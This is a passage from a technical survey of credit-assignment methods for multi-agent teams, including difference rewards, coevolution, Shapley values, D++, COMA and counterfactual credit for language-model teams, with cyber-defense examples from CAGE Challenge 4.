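The noise disappears here because the contributions add up and nothing else is random. In most tasks, an agent's effect on G depends on what its teammates do, so D still varies with their behaviour. Agogino and Tumer note that at worst, when the agent influences everything in the system, D removes nothing and works like G. Even without noise, D can also mismeasure the contributions of agents that back one another up or depend on one another.

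### One population for each position

D can only be compared between policies that do the same job. In CAGE Challenge 4, a mediocre defender of Operational Zone A can prevent many 10-point penalties during the mission, while an excellent defender of a quiet zone has little to prevent. If the designer ranked all policies together by D, selection would partly favour those that happened to guard valuable zones.

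*Cooperative coevolution* avoids this problem by keeping a separate population for each position and testing each policy in a team with policies from the other populations. The following version is adapted from Colby and Tumer (2012), in *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*:

1. Create a population of k random policies for each position in the team.
2. In each generation, add a mutated copy of every policy, so that each population has 2k members.
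3. Draw one policy from each population to form a team, and repeat until there are 2k teams.
4. Run each team through the task and record G.
5. For each member, calculate G with the default in its place, and use the difference as its fitness.
6. In each population, keep k policies. Choose the fittest most of the time and a random one occasionally.
7. Return to step 2 until the scores stop improving.

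This procedure credits individuals within mixed teams, unlike team selection in Waibel and colleagues' experiments. A useless policy in a good team gets a D near zero, and a policy that helps a bad team can still get a high D.

Step 5 can require many extra episodes. With five positions and k = 20, there are 40 teams. If finding a counterfactual requires rerunning the episode, each team needs five reruns, so a generation takes 240 episodes instead of 40. With the shared reward, a designer could use the same 240 episodes to test each team six times, which would reduce the noise by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. D is worth the extra episodes only if it reduces the noise by more than that. It clearly is in the noisy ten-subnet example, where detecting the value of an inspection takes 144 episodes with the shared reward and 22 with D, including the reruns for all ten agents.

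### When mediocre partners favour the wrong policy

Coevolution has a weakness that better credit assignment doesn't fix. Suppose two defenders can contain an intruder using any of three joint procedures. Each population contains equal numbers of four policies, one specialist for each procedure and one generalist. Two specialists in the same procedure score 10, two specialists in different procedures score 0, and any pair with a generalist scores 6.

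With random partners, a specialist averages (10 + 0 + 0 + 6)/4 = 4 and a generalist averages 6. Selection therefore favours generalists, and the team settles at 6 although 10 was possible. R. Paul Wiegand named this problem *relative overgeneralisation*, in which policies that suit many mediocre partners beat policies that excel with the right one.

Using D doesn't change the outcome of this comparison. The counterfactual depends on the partner and the default, but not on the policy being tested. Averaged over the same partners, subtracting the counterfactual lowers the specialists' and the generalists' fitness by the same amount, so the generalists still lead by 2 points.

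*A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby and Tumer, 2015) nevertheless proves that D can help in this situation. The proof considers two agents, each with a very large population of policies that are copied in proportion to their fitness. It assumes that no payoff is negative and that the payoffs are not all equal. If the best action's fitness under the shared reward is lower than the average payoff of the current populations, its share of the next generation is higher under D than under the shared reward.

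The example meets this condition, because each specialist averages 4 and the population averages 4.5. Under the shared reward, each specialist's share falls from 25 percent to 25 × 4/4.5 = 22.2 percent. The version of D in the proof subtracts the average payoff over the agent's possible actions and adds the largest payoff in the table to keep fitness positive. This adds 5.5 to every policy's average fitness, so specialists average 9.5, generalists average 11.5 and the population averages 10. Under this reward, each specialist's share falls from 25 percent to 23.8 percent.

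The best action therefore still becomes less common under D, but more slowly. The benefit comes entirely from the added constant, which weakens proportional selection, and it would disappear if the designer selected by rank. By the same algebra, D slows the spread of a best action that is already above average. The theorem covers only a single generation and doesn't account for the noise that D removes, though removing that noise is a stronger reason to use D. The theorem also doesn't apply to the CAGE scores as they stand, because they are negative.

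### Finding better partners

One remedy for relative overgeneralisation is *leniency*, which means testing each policy with several partners and counting only its best result. With five random partners, a specialist in the example has a 76 percent chance of getting at least one matching partner, and its best score averages about 8.9. A generalist's best score is still 6, so specialists now spread.

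An anonymous draft, *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, describes a proof by Liviu Panait and colleagues that a designer can make convergence to the best solution as likely as desired by using enough partners. The proof assumes very large populations, and the number of partners required may be impractical. In the draft's tests on strings of 100 bits, more partners gave better solutions per generation but used many more evaluations. In one harder test, even eight partners were too few to reach the best solution without a change to the update rule.

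Leniency also makes selection depend more on luck, because it favours policies whose scores vary a lot. A designer would need to average several episodes with each partner before taking the maximum.

The other remedy is to remember good partners. A *hall of fame* stores the best team found so far, and the designer tests each policy in that team as well as in its random one. Colby and Tumer's 2012 version gives agent i the fitness

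F = αDᵢ + (1 − α)(G of the best team with agent i − G of the best team)

They set α to 0.5. In the example, suppose the hall of fame contains two specialists in procedure 1, who score 10 together. Another specialist in procedure 1 leaves that score unchanged, while a generalist lowers it to 6. The specialist is 2 points behind the generalist with random partners and 4 points ahead with the hall of fame, so its overall fitness is now 1 point higher.

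This works only after a good pair of policies has been paired by chance. The designer should also rerun a new best team on fresh episodes before storing it, or later policies may adapt to partners that scored well only by luck.

### The rover experiments

Much of the evidence for D in evolved teams comes from simulated rovers that explore a flat surface with *points of interest*. A rover gets more information from a point when it is closer. G counts only the closest observation of each point, so a second rover at the same place adds nothing. This makes D simple to calculate without rerunning the simulation. For each point where a rover is closest, D is the value of its observation minus the value of the second-closest rover's.

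Agogino and Tumer compared D with G and with a local score, P, which credits a rover for everything it observes even when another rover is closer. Each rover had its own population of ten neural networks. A network received eight sensor readings about points and other rovers in four directions and chose the rover's next move. Every 15 steps the rover picked a network, usually its best, mutated it, used it, scored it and discarded the worst in the population. Most tests had 30 rovers and 30 points, and the results were averages over 100 trials.

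In the first set of tests, the points moved to random positions at the start of each episode, so the rovers had to learn a general way of searching. D gave the best results. P did particularly badly, because rovers crowded around the same valuable points and left others unobserved.

In harder tests, the rovers learned during a single run of 3,000 steps while points disappeared and new ones appeared. Rovers that evolved on G made an early gain but then improved slowly, which Agogino and Tumer attribute to noise from the other rovers. Those that evolved on P improved at first and then got worse as they competed for points, while those that evolved on D kept improving. The advantage of D grew as the number of rovers increased from 5 to 70, and D stayed well ahead even when the sensor noise was 80 percent as large as the signal.

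The abstract reports that D outperformed G by up to 400 percent, but this figure compares how much each reward improved on rovers that move at random. If random rovers scored 1,000, rovers on G 1,050 and rovers on D 1,250, D's improvement would be 250 points instead of 50, which is 400 percent more, but its total score would be only 19 percent higher. The graphs for 30 rovers in the harder tests show scores of roughly 800 to 1,300 under all the rewards, so D's total was far less than five times G's.

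*Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, an earlier study from 2004 by the same two researchers, shows that the two properties matter at different times. Ten rovers explored points at fixed locations. Rovers using P did better than those using G at first, because P is easy to learn, but they soon stopped improving and the rovers using G overtook them. Rovers using D outperformed both groups by a wide margin.

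In 2012, Colby and Tumer ran experiments with cooperative coevolution and added a second task, in which agents had to spread out as far as possible. Teams had between 10 and 100 members and evolved for 3,000 generations. Each population had 200 policies for teams of 10 and 25 for teams of 100. They compared G, D, D with leniency, and D with the hall of fame, using 100 runs of the spreading task and 50 of the rover task.

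D improved system performance by up to 50 percent, and adding the hall of fame raised this to as much as 75 percent. On average, D with the hall of fame beat G by 48.7 percent. Leniency made little difference in the spreading task with ten agents, but it helped more as teams grew.

These comparisons are by generation, not by computing time. The lenient policies initially met ten sets of teammates per generation, and the hall of fame requires an extra test for every agent, so some of the advantage both methods have over D alone may come from more testing. The comparison between D and G is fairer in the rover task, where D needs no reruns. A rover's contribution is much easier to isolate than a defender's, because one rover cannot spread a problem to another's area.

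### Getting the counterfactual from a simulator

No simple formula gives the CAGE score the team would have earned without a particular defender, so the designer has to rerun the simulation with that defender removed. With five defenders, this means running six episodes instead of one. Rigoni and colleagues' 30-hour training run would therefore take up to about 180 hours, or just over a week, on the same laptop.

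The reruns must also use the same random draws as the original. KEEP's score has a standard deviation of about 63 points across single episodes. Subtracting an independent episode gives a difference with a standard deviation of 63 × √2, or about 89, which makes D noisier than the shared reward G. As with paired seeds, sharing the draws helps only until the two episodes diverge, so a designer should compare the spread of D with that of G before using D.

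In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained teams of eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) by reinforcement learning, without evolution. Fire spreads at random across a grid, somewhat like an intruder through a network. To measure an agent's credit, the simulator can return to any moment and replay the next step with the same random draws but without that agent's intervention. With independent draws, the variance of the measured credit was 934 times larger, and 47 percent of the values wrongly indicated that fighting the fire had made it worse.

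The teams then faced 30 new fires. The table shows typical burn scores from eight training runs per reward; a lower score means less burning.

| Reward | Burn score |
|---|---|
| D, from one replayed step | 20.9% |
| Local score for treating cells on or beside the fire | 24.7% |
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Credit estimated by a neural network | 27.0% |

When runs were paired by random seed, D beat each of the other rewards in all eight pairs. It also kept its lead when Moghaddasi made ground crews carry water and changed where they could build firebreaks. The local score beat the shared reward because treating cells near the fire usually helps the whole team, whereas in the ten-subnet example the local score penalizes helpful work.

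Replaying only one step keeps the noise low but misses later benefits. A firebreak cleared well ahead of the fire prevents no burning in that step, so the agent that cleared it gets no credit when the fire eventually reaches it. A defender that patches a machine before the attacker arrives would have the same problem.

One-step credit can also favour a temporary fix over a permanent one. Suppose an intruder takes one machine per step unless a defender stops it. Over ten steps, a defender that evicts the intruder in the first step earns credit for only one machine, because it has no later losses to prevent. A defender that instead blocks the intruder for one step at a time earns credit for ten. Credit computed by rerunning the whole episode would be ten machines for either defender. The sum of one-step rewards is therefore not factored with respect to the score for the episode.

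Rerunning the episode to the end fixes this but brings back the noise. When Moghaddasi replayed single actions to the end of the episode, even 256 replays of each action were too few to rank the 20 actions an agent could take. Measuring the effect of a whole policy should be easier, because replacing a policy for an entire episode usually has a larger effect than changing one action.

### Choosing the default

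Any fixed default keeps D factored, but some defaults give better rewards than others. In the spreading task, G was the average distance between each agent and its nearest neighbour. Removing any agent left the others further apart, so every agent appeared to do harm, and by nearly the same amount. Colby and Tumer replaced the missing agent with a default one at a fixed distance. If G is an average over zones or agents, the counterfactual should likewise keep the same number of them.

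The default also determines which action scores 0. In the ten-subnet example, an inspector scores 2 and an idler scores 0 if the default is to idle, but they score 0 and −2 if the default is to inspect. The gap is the same, so selection by rank is unaffected. Selection that copies policies in proportion to their scores gives idlers no copies under the idle default, and it can't use the negative scores under the inspect default.

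Doing nothing is an easy default to interpret, but it may be a poor comparison for a defender. An undefended zone can let the intruder spread so widely that every working policy gets a large D, and random variation in that spread can hide the differences between policies. Using a simple rule-based defender as the default would keep the counterfactual closer to the real episode. The designer should keep that rule fixed for the whole comparison, because if the default changed as the policy evolved, a policy could raise its D by making its replacement worse.

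### Estimating D without a simulator

Agents on a working network cannot replay the same events with one agent removed. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, proposed that each agent learn to predict G from its own situation and action alone. The only outside information it needs is the actual value of G, which the system broadcasts to every agent. To estimate the difference it made, the agent then subtracts its prediction for a default situation and action from the actual G.

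| Rover team | Compared with exact D | Compared with G | States in which the estimate was factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rovers | 88% of the performance | 23% better | 94% |
| 100 rovers | 79% of the performance | 49% better | 78% |

The last column comes from a test of whether the agent's prediction and the change in G had the same sign across a million random states. Factoredness is no longer guaranteed, and the estimate was less reliable in the larger team. In a separate problem, 1,000 agents each chose one of ten nights to visit a crowded bar. Agents using the estimate eventually did about as well as those using exact D, but they took longer to learn.

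This estimate can't remove the teammates' noise the way exact D does. The subtracted prediction depends only on the agent's own default, so it is the same whether the teammates did well or badly in that episode. The estimate's advantage over G probably comes from something else, which the experiments do not isolate. A designer of defensive agents should test it against plain G before relying on it.

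A larger model can take the whole network and every agent's action as input, but it may still assign individual credit incorrectly. Moghaddasi examined four neural networks that explained 91 to 95 percent of the variance in the team's future reward. Yet the credit they assigned to single actions was 9 to 16 times too large, and 20 to 42 times too large in a more precise test. They also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A model learns from the actions that agents took, so it may predict the reward well for those actions but not for the alternatives.

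The form of the reward model also affects how accurately it assigns credit. *COSAC* (2026) tested a two-agent game in which the reward depends on the combination of the agents' actions. A model that added up a separate term for each agent explained only 18 percent of the variance in new rewards. Adding terms for pairs of actions raised this to 64 percent and made the credit more accurate. A model for defensive agents would need such terms wherever one agent's block or warning changes the value of another's action.

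Even exact D contains noise from agents experimenting while they learn. In *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning*, Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues (2015) trained agents that took a random action 10 percent of the time. The agents adapted to their teammates' experiments, so the finished team did best when about 10 percent of its actions were still random, and worse when every agent followed its best policy. CLEAN rewards avoid this by having every agent take its best-known action and privately calculate how an experiment would have changed G, which again requires a model. In coevolution, mutated teammates could have a similar effect, so the designer should also test policies alongside the unmutated policies that will be deployed with them.

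### Evolved teams since 2025

*Co-Evolved Spiking Neural Network Ensembles via Marginal Contribution Fitness* (Rodriquez and Ghawaly, 2026) applies the same idea to groups of neural networks that vote on an answer. Rodriquez and Ghawaly evolved a population of 100 small networks for low-power hardware. In most tasks, each network's fitness was its average D over every possible group of three that included it. A network that duplicated its partners' answers therefore scored poorly, even if it was accurate by itself.

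| Classification task | Single network | Best trio of separately evolved networks | Trio evolved with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 67.4% | 72.9% | 83.1% |
| Iris | 82.8% | 89.0% | 93.1% |
| Breast cancer | 75.1% | 78.4% | 88.4% |

These are average accuracies on new data over 30 runs. The members of the best trio for the wine data specialised in different classes. The largest gain came in a control task, balancing a pole on a cart, where the trios often came close to the maximum score and the other two methods did not. Rodriquez and Ghawaly didn't test trios that evolved on a shared reward, so the results show the benefit of evolving networks together but don't isolate the effect of D.

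The number of possible teams also grows quickly with population size, and a population of 100 contains 161,700 possible trios. Testing all of them is feasible when the designer can store each network's answers and combine them later, but a control task needs a new episode for every trio. Rodriquez and Ghawaly therefore tested every trio only in the first generation of the pole task, then kept each network with the partners it had helped most. Defensive agents would need a similar shortcut. Fixed partners can cooperate closely but may stop suiting one another as they evolve, so a designer could combine a few random teams with a hall of fame.

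Systems built on language models use counterfactuals to decide what to revise. *CoEvolve* (2026) reruns a team's failed task from an earlier point without one of the agents. If the team succeeds or does clearly better, the comparison guides changes to the agents' memory and how they work together. Rerunning only failures saves computing time, but it is better for finding an agent that did harm than for measuring how much a useful agent contributes.

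*AEL* (2026) applies the method inside a single evolving agent by replacing its planner, tools or memory with a default version and measuring the change in the outcome. It compares this with several other credit schemes, but its main configuration uses none of them and gives each of the three parts a third of the credit.

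## Crediting agents that duplicate or depend on one another

D compares the actual team with the same team minus one agent. It gives too little credit to agents that can replace one another and counts the same result twice when agents need one another. A constructed example with two guards shows both problems.

Agents A and B guard the gateway between a company's network and the internet. G is 12 if the gateway stays secure for the whole episode and 0 if it is compromised, and guarding carries no penalty. In one version, either agent can protect the gateway alone. In the other, both are needed, for example because A identifies the intruder's connections and B blocks them.

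| Who guards | G with backups | D of each active guard | G with dependence | D of each active guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| One | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | – | 0 | – |

When both backups guard, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a D of 0. A designer who discarded every agent with a D of 0 would lose the gateway. When the guards depend on each other, removing either one loses all 12 points, so each has a D of 12 and the credits sum to 24. This double counting does no harm in training, where rewards don't come out of a budget, but it misleads a designer who adds up credits to decide how much computing to give the gateway. Guards also get more credit once they make themselves indispensable, which can encourage collusion.

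### Backups that stop together

D is still factored in the backup case, but factoredness only covers changes by one agent at a time. Suppose each active guard subtracts 1 point from G, so that G is 10 with both guards, 11 with one and 0 with none. When both guard, each has a D of −1, which is correct because one guard is enough. But if both agents learn from this signal at the same time, both stop and the gateway falls. Each would then have a D of 11 for guarding alone, so both may start again. Updating the agents one at a time avoids this cycle.

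The backups' D is exactly 0 only because these guards never fail. Suppose guarding again deducts no points, and each guard independently misses the intruder in 10 percent of episodes, like the mail-server scans. Each guard's D then averages 0.1 × 0.9 × 12 = 1.08, enough to justify a second guard at a deduction of 1 point. In many cases the designer therefore needs to simulate guards that sometimes fail, rather than change the credit formula. The signal is noisier than before, since a backup earns 12 in 9 percent of episodes and 0 in the rest. The average D equals two standard errors after about 40 episodes, each rerun with the same random draws.

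### Why nobody starts

Mutual dependence makes early training difficult. If only A guards, G and A's D are both 0, so A has no incentive to guard first. If guarding carries a 1-point penalty, A loses a point by trying.

Untrained agents sometimes guard at the same moment by chance. If B guards with probability p, guarding earns A an average of 12p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 1/12, or about 8 percent. If the gateway needs three guards, each of A's two partners has to guard at least 29 percent of the time, and with five guards the threshold is 54 percent. Below these levels, the agents learn to stop guarding. The shared reward has the same thresholds, because A's effect on G is the same.

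### Averaging over every order

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids the double counting. It imagines the team assembling one agent at a time, records how much the score changes when each agent joins, and averages this change over every possible order. Two guards have only two orders:

| Order | A adds, backups | B adds, backups | A adds, dependence | B adds, dependence |
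|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, then A | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each guard therefore gets 6 in both versions. For a team N of n agents, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include agent i. The term v(S) is the collective score when the agents in S run their policies and the others follow the default, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the agents in which exactly the members of S come before agent i. With two guards, this share is one half for both the empty group and the group containing the other guard.

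Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, list three properties that make this division fair, and Shapley's proof that no other rule qualifies adds a fourth, additivity:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to the team's score minus the score with no agents. For KEEP in CAGE Challenge 4, they would add up to −191 − (−6,593), or about 6,400 points.
- *Symmetry*: two agents that would add the same amount to every group get equal credit.
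- *Dummy*: an agent that never changes the score gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if G is the sum of two scores, an agent's credit is the sum of its credits for each. The designer can therefore calculate credit zone by zone.

For the two guards, efficiency and symmetry alone determine that each gets 6. Other cases also need additivity. Suppose A alone scores 10, B alone scores 0 and both together score 12. Giving each agent 6 satisfies the first three properties, but the Shapley values are 11 for A and 1 for B.

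### A fair division can be a bad reward

The Shapley value is not factored. Suppose again that guarding costs 1 point, and that A guards while B, a backup, stays idle. G is then 11 and B's credit is 0. If B also guards, its credit rises to 5 although G falls to 10. With k guards, each receives 12/k − 1, so another agent gains by joining as long as the total, including itself, stays below 12. With eleven guards at the gateway, each still earns slightly more than an idle agent, and G has fallen from 11 to 1.

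An agent that duplicates another's work earns half the Shapley credit for it, because it joins before the other agent in half of all possible orders and gets full credit in those. Yang and colleagues claim that such an agent earns almost no credit, which is true of D but not of the Shapley value.

Dependent agents have the opposite problem, because the Shapley value can make useful work unattractive. Suppose the gateway needs both guards, B is already guarding at a cost of 1, and guarding would cost A 8 points. By joining, A would raise G from −1 to 3, but A's credit would fall from 0 to 6 − 8 = −2. The Shapley value doesn't help a first mover either, since a lone guard that achieves nothing gets no credit for the gateway. It is better suited to reporting who contributed to a finished team's result than to training agents that overlap heavily. When contributions add up, the Shapley value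 equals D, and in the ten-subnet example both are 2 for each inspector.

### What the calculation costs

Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a score for every possible group of agents, or *coalition*. With n agents there are 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 1,024 for 10 agents and 1,048,576 for 20. D requires only n + 1 scores, which is 11 for 10 agents and 21 for 20. With the five defenders of CAGE Challenge 4, the Shapley value takes 32 episodes and D takes six. If Rigoni and colleagues' 30-hour training run had to run 32 episodes in place of each one, it would take 40 days.

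Sampling makes it practical to estimate Shapley values for larger teams. The designer draws a random order, starts with every agent on the default policy, switches the agents to their real policies one by one, and records each change in G. After M random orders, the average change from switching an agent is an estimate of its Shapley value. For 20 agents, 100 orders take about 1,900 episodes, while the exact calculation takes about a million. For 10 agents, 100 orders take about 900 episodes, only slightly fewer than the exact calculation, so sampling helps mainly with larger teams.

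The sampling error falls with the square root of M, the number of sampled orders. In the two-guard example, a single order gives A either 0 or 12, so an estimate from 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.6. Pairing each order with its reverse would give exactly 6 after two orders. In a real simulator, randomness in the episodes adds further error.

Many of these coalitions also differ greatly from the team that the designer will deploy. In a team of ten, an agent is among the first five to join in half of all orders, when most of the network is still undefended. Its Shapley value therefore depends partly on how it performs in situations that its training may never have covered.

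### Imagining the missing partner

Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, tackled the first-mover problem by adding imaginary agents to the counterfactual. The reward for agent i with n imagined copies of itself is

D++(i, n) = [G(z with n copies of agent i) − G(z)] ÷ n

If the gateway needs two guards and only A is guarding it, adding one imagined copy of A raises G from 0 to 12, so A receives a reward of 12. An idle agent receives nothing this way because its copies are idle too.

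In 2019, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, described the method as a procedure that falls back on D when D is informative:

1. Calculate D for the agent.
2. Calculate D++ with enough copies to complete the task even if the agent has no real partners. If the result is no higher than D, use D.
3. Otherwise, add copies one at a time until D++ rises, and use that value.
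4. If it never rises, use D.

If a gateway needs three guards, a lone guard requires two copies and earns 12/2 = 6. When a second guard arrives, each requires only one copy and earns 12. Once all three are in place, D is used instead, and it is also 12. Dixit and colleagues call the intermediate rewards "stepping stone" rewards.

These rewards are not factored, since a lone guard earns points while G is still 0, and agents may settle for them instead of working together. Suppose two gateways each need two guards, and A is at one and B at the other. Neither gateway holds, yet each agent earns 12. A would still earn only 12 if it joined B and secured a gateway, so it has no incentive to move. A designer could prevent this by reducing the reward for imagined partners, for example by half, or by switching to D once the agents cooperate regularly. D++ also doesn't help credit backups, because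 an extra copy of a guard adds nothing to a gateway that already holds.

Copies of the same agent don't help when the partners need different skills. If A can only identify connections, two copies of A still can't block anything. Dixit and colleagues therefore let agents learn which type of partner to imagine. Each agent counts how often imagining a given type has produced a reward and estimates that type's usefulness as

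(cᵢ + αᵢ) ÷ (n + Σα)

where cᵢ is the number of successes with type i, n is the number of partners imagined so far, and α represents the designer's prior belief about each type. With three types and an α of 1 for each, a type that succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts gets 7/13, or 54 percent. The agent samples from the range of plausible values instead of always choosing the best estimate, so it keeps trying the other types.

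Dixit and colleagues tested this with ten simulated rovers and 18 points of interest, each of which needed three rovers of suitable types. Rovers whose hypothetical partners were all copies of themselves failed to coordinate. Learning which hypothetical partners to use beat choosing them at random by more than 40 percent, and it kept working with up to 15 types of rover, while random choice got rapidly worse.

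Even with the right imaginary partner, an agent has to find the useful action before any reward can reinforce it. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Zerbel and Tumer criticise reward shaping in general for relying on agents to discover suitable joint actions at random. For defensive agents, the designer could often replace D++ with a simpler method, which is to put a competent rule-based guard in the idle partner's place and calculate A's D in that team. A then receives a reward of 12 for guarding, and the simulator doesn't have to run several copies of one defender in the same zone.

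### Learning the counterfactual

All these methods need scores for events that never happened. *Counterfactual Multiagent Policy Gradients* (2018) introduced COMA, which predicts them with a *critic*, a neural network that sees the whole system and every agent's action during training. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward when the agents take the joint action a in state s. Agent i's credit is

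Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(c) Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by c)

where πᵢ(c) is the probability that agent i takes action c. The agent's own average behaviour thus serves as the default, and the designer doesn't have to choose one. Suppose the gateway needs both guards, B is guarding, and A guards half the time. A then gets 12 − 6 = +6 for guarding and −6 for idling. Once A guards 90 percent of the time, the credits are +1.2 and −10.8.

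COMA's credit works for reinforcement learning, which compares an agent's actions with one another. It doesn't work for evolutionary selection, which compares policies, because the credit always averages to zero over the agent's own actions, however good the policy is. COMA also changes only one agent's action at a time, so two agents that are perfect backups for each other still get no credit.

Training an accurate critic is difficult because its targets include its own predictions for later steps, which change as it learns. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, proposed Dr.Reinforce, which calculates the difference directly from the reward at each step. This requires a known reward formula or a simulator that can be reset. For cases where neither is available, they trained a network to predict the immediate reward, which is easier than training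 a critic because the targets are rewards the agents received.

Castellini and colleagues compared the methods over ten training runs on two tasks, one with rovers spreading out over landmarks and one with predators chasing prey. With three rovers, both COMA and the learned reward network produced good policies. With eight, both did poorly, while Dr.Reinforce with the true reward still did well. In the predator task, the reward network came close to the true reward, while COMA learned little as the team grew. They suspect that the network failed with eight rovers because it fitted its training data too closely. Moghaddasi explains that even a network that predicts well can misestimate credit, because credit is a difference between two values and can be much smaller than the error in either.

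The journal version, *Difference rewards policy gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2022), offers a proof that Dr.Reinforce changes the noise in the training signal but not its average direction. The proof treats the subtracted term as independent of the agent's action. That is true within a single step, but the term also includes rewards from later states, which the action can affect. The result therefore appears to hold only when an action has no later consequences. A defender's actions usually have some. For example, evicting an intruder prevents losses for the rest of the episode.

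The result is sound within a single step, and it clarifies what D can do in reinforcement learning. If B guards 1 percent of the time and guarding is free, A's average gain from guarding is the same 0.12 under the shared reward, D and COMA. D and COMA make that gain easier to detect, but only a method such as D++ makes it larger.

### Credit in language-model teams

Teams of language models offer a new way to obtain counterfactuals. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that earlier methods had to predict what an alternative message would have led to, as if the team could not return to that point. When a team's whole history is text, a designer can restore the transcript and run the alternative instead. If defensive agents have already changed a network, the designer would also need to restore the machines.

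Yang and colleagues' method, released in November 2025, calculates Shapley values from such replays. To score a coalition, it replays the transcript up to the first turn of an agent outside the coalition. From there, the coalition's agents write new messages with fixed random seeds, while absent agents give a default output, such as an empty message. For n agents, calculating exact values takes up to 2ⁿ replays, and estimating them from M sampled orderings of the agents takes about M × n. Yang and colleagues recommend the method for calibrating trained teams rather than for early training. They report no experiments, so there are no measured gains or running times to judge it by.

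The method also divides each agent's credit among its messages. A judge, which may be another language model, labels each message +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it fits the agent's overall contribution. A message's share is 1/k + λ(s − s̄), where k is the agent's number of messages, s is the label, s̄ is the average label and λ sets how strongly the labels affect the shares. If an agent with 6 points of credit sends one message labelled +1 and two labelled 0, and λ is 0.2, the messages receive 2.8, 1.6 and 1.6 points.

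If the team fails and scores 0, there is no credit to divide, so Yang and colleagues search for the first harmful message by repeatedly halving the transcript, which takes about six checks for 64 messages. This search would find a defender that blocked the wrong connection, but it could easily miss one that should have acted but stayed silent.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (February 2026) introduced SHARP, in which a planner divides a question into subtasks and passes them to workers that can search the web or run code. A worker's credit is D, not the Shapley value that SHARP's name refers to. Here D is the score of the final answer (1 if correct, 0 if not) minus the score with that worker's contribution masked. The planner's credit is a multiple of its workers' average positive credit. Each agent's reward is the sum of 0.9 times the team's score, 0.9 times its own credit and 0.1 times a score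 for valid tool use. When the team answers correctly and all tool calls are valid, a worker gets 1.9 if the correct answer depended on its contribution and 1.0 if it did not.

When SHARP masks a worker, it keeps the other agents' recorded steps. If another worker built on the masked worker's findings, its record may still contain them, in which case the masked worker gets too little credit. Yang and colleagues avoid this by letting the remaining agents write new messages.

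The SHARP experiments trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. On four sets of search and reasoning questions, the average scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single agent, trained | 27.89 |
| MATPO, a planner and workers with a shared reward | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 32.56 |

SHARP's abstract reports a 14 percent gain over multi-agent methods, but that average includes weaker baselines and an untrained team. Compared with MATPO, the gain is 1.75 points, or about 6 percent. The largest difference was on MuSiQue, 50.76 against 47.00, but the test had only 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. SHARP also did best on all four parts of a separate test on financial documents.

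Calculating the credits raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds on 64 A100 processors. After training, the team wrote about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. About 13 percent of worker calls improved the answer, 4 percent made it worse, and 83 percent made no difference. In that last group, SHARP can't distinguish a worker that found nothing useful from one that duplicated another's findings.

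*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, from March 2026, applies its method, CCPO, to a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems. The Thinker writes reasoning and the Solver gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the joint score minus the score when the Solver answers alone. Without the Solver there would be no answer, so the Solver receives a blend of the joint and solo scores, with more weight on the joint score if the Thinker has helped in the past.

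The baseline was the same pair trained on a shared reward. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

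Across all five test sets, CCPO did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons and worse in the other five. With a different training algorithm, it did better in four of ten comparisons, worse in three and the same in three. Each result comes from a single training run, and most of the differences on MATH500 are smaller than one standard error. Some of CCPO's advantage may also come from extra computation, because the Solver writes an additional answer for every attempt. The paper acknowledges that removing one role does not give a full Shapley value and can give a biased estimate when the agents' contributions interact strongly.

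None of the three methods has a published test on a security task. The computation they require could be a serious obstacle there, because language-model teams already ran slowly in CAGE Challenge 4. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the computation needed to credit individual messages by counterfactual grows with both the length of the transcript and the number of messages. Noise is another difficulty. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces it with shared random draws, but this requires tools that always return the same result or whose results are stored. A scan of a network under attack meets neither condition unless a simulator can restore the network's state.

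Some methods ask a language model to predict what would have happened instead of replaying the run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), another survey, recommends labelling the resulting credits as proxy estimates until someone has checked them against restored runs.

### Choosing a credit scheme

The designer can measure how far two agents duplicate or depend on each other by removing both and comparing the loss with their separate values of D:

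interaction = D of the pair − D of A − D of B

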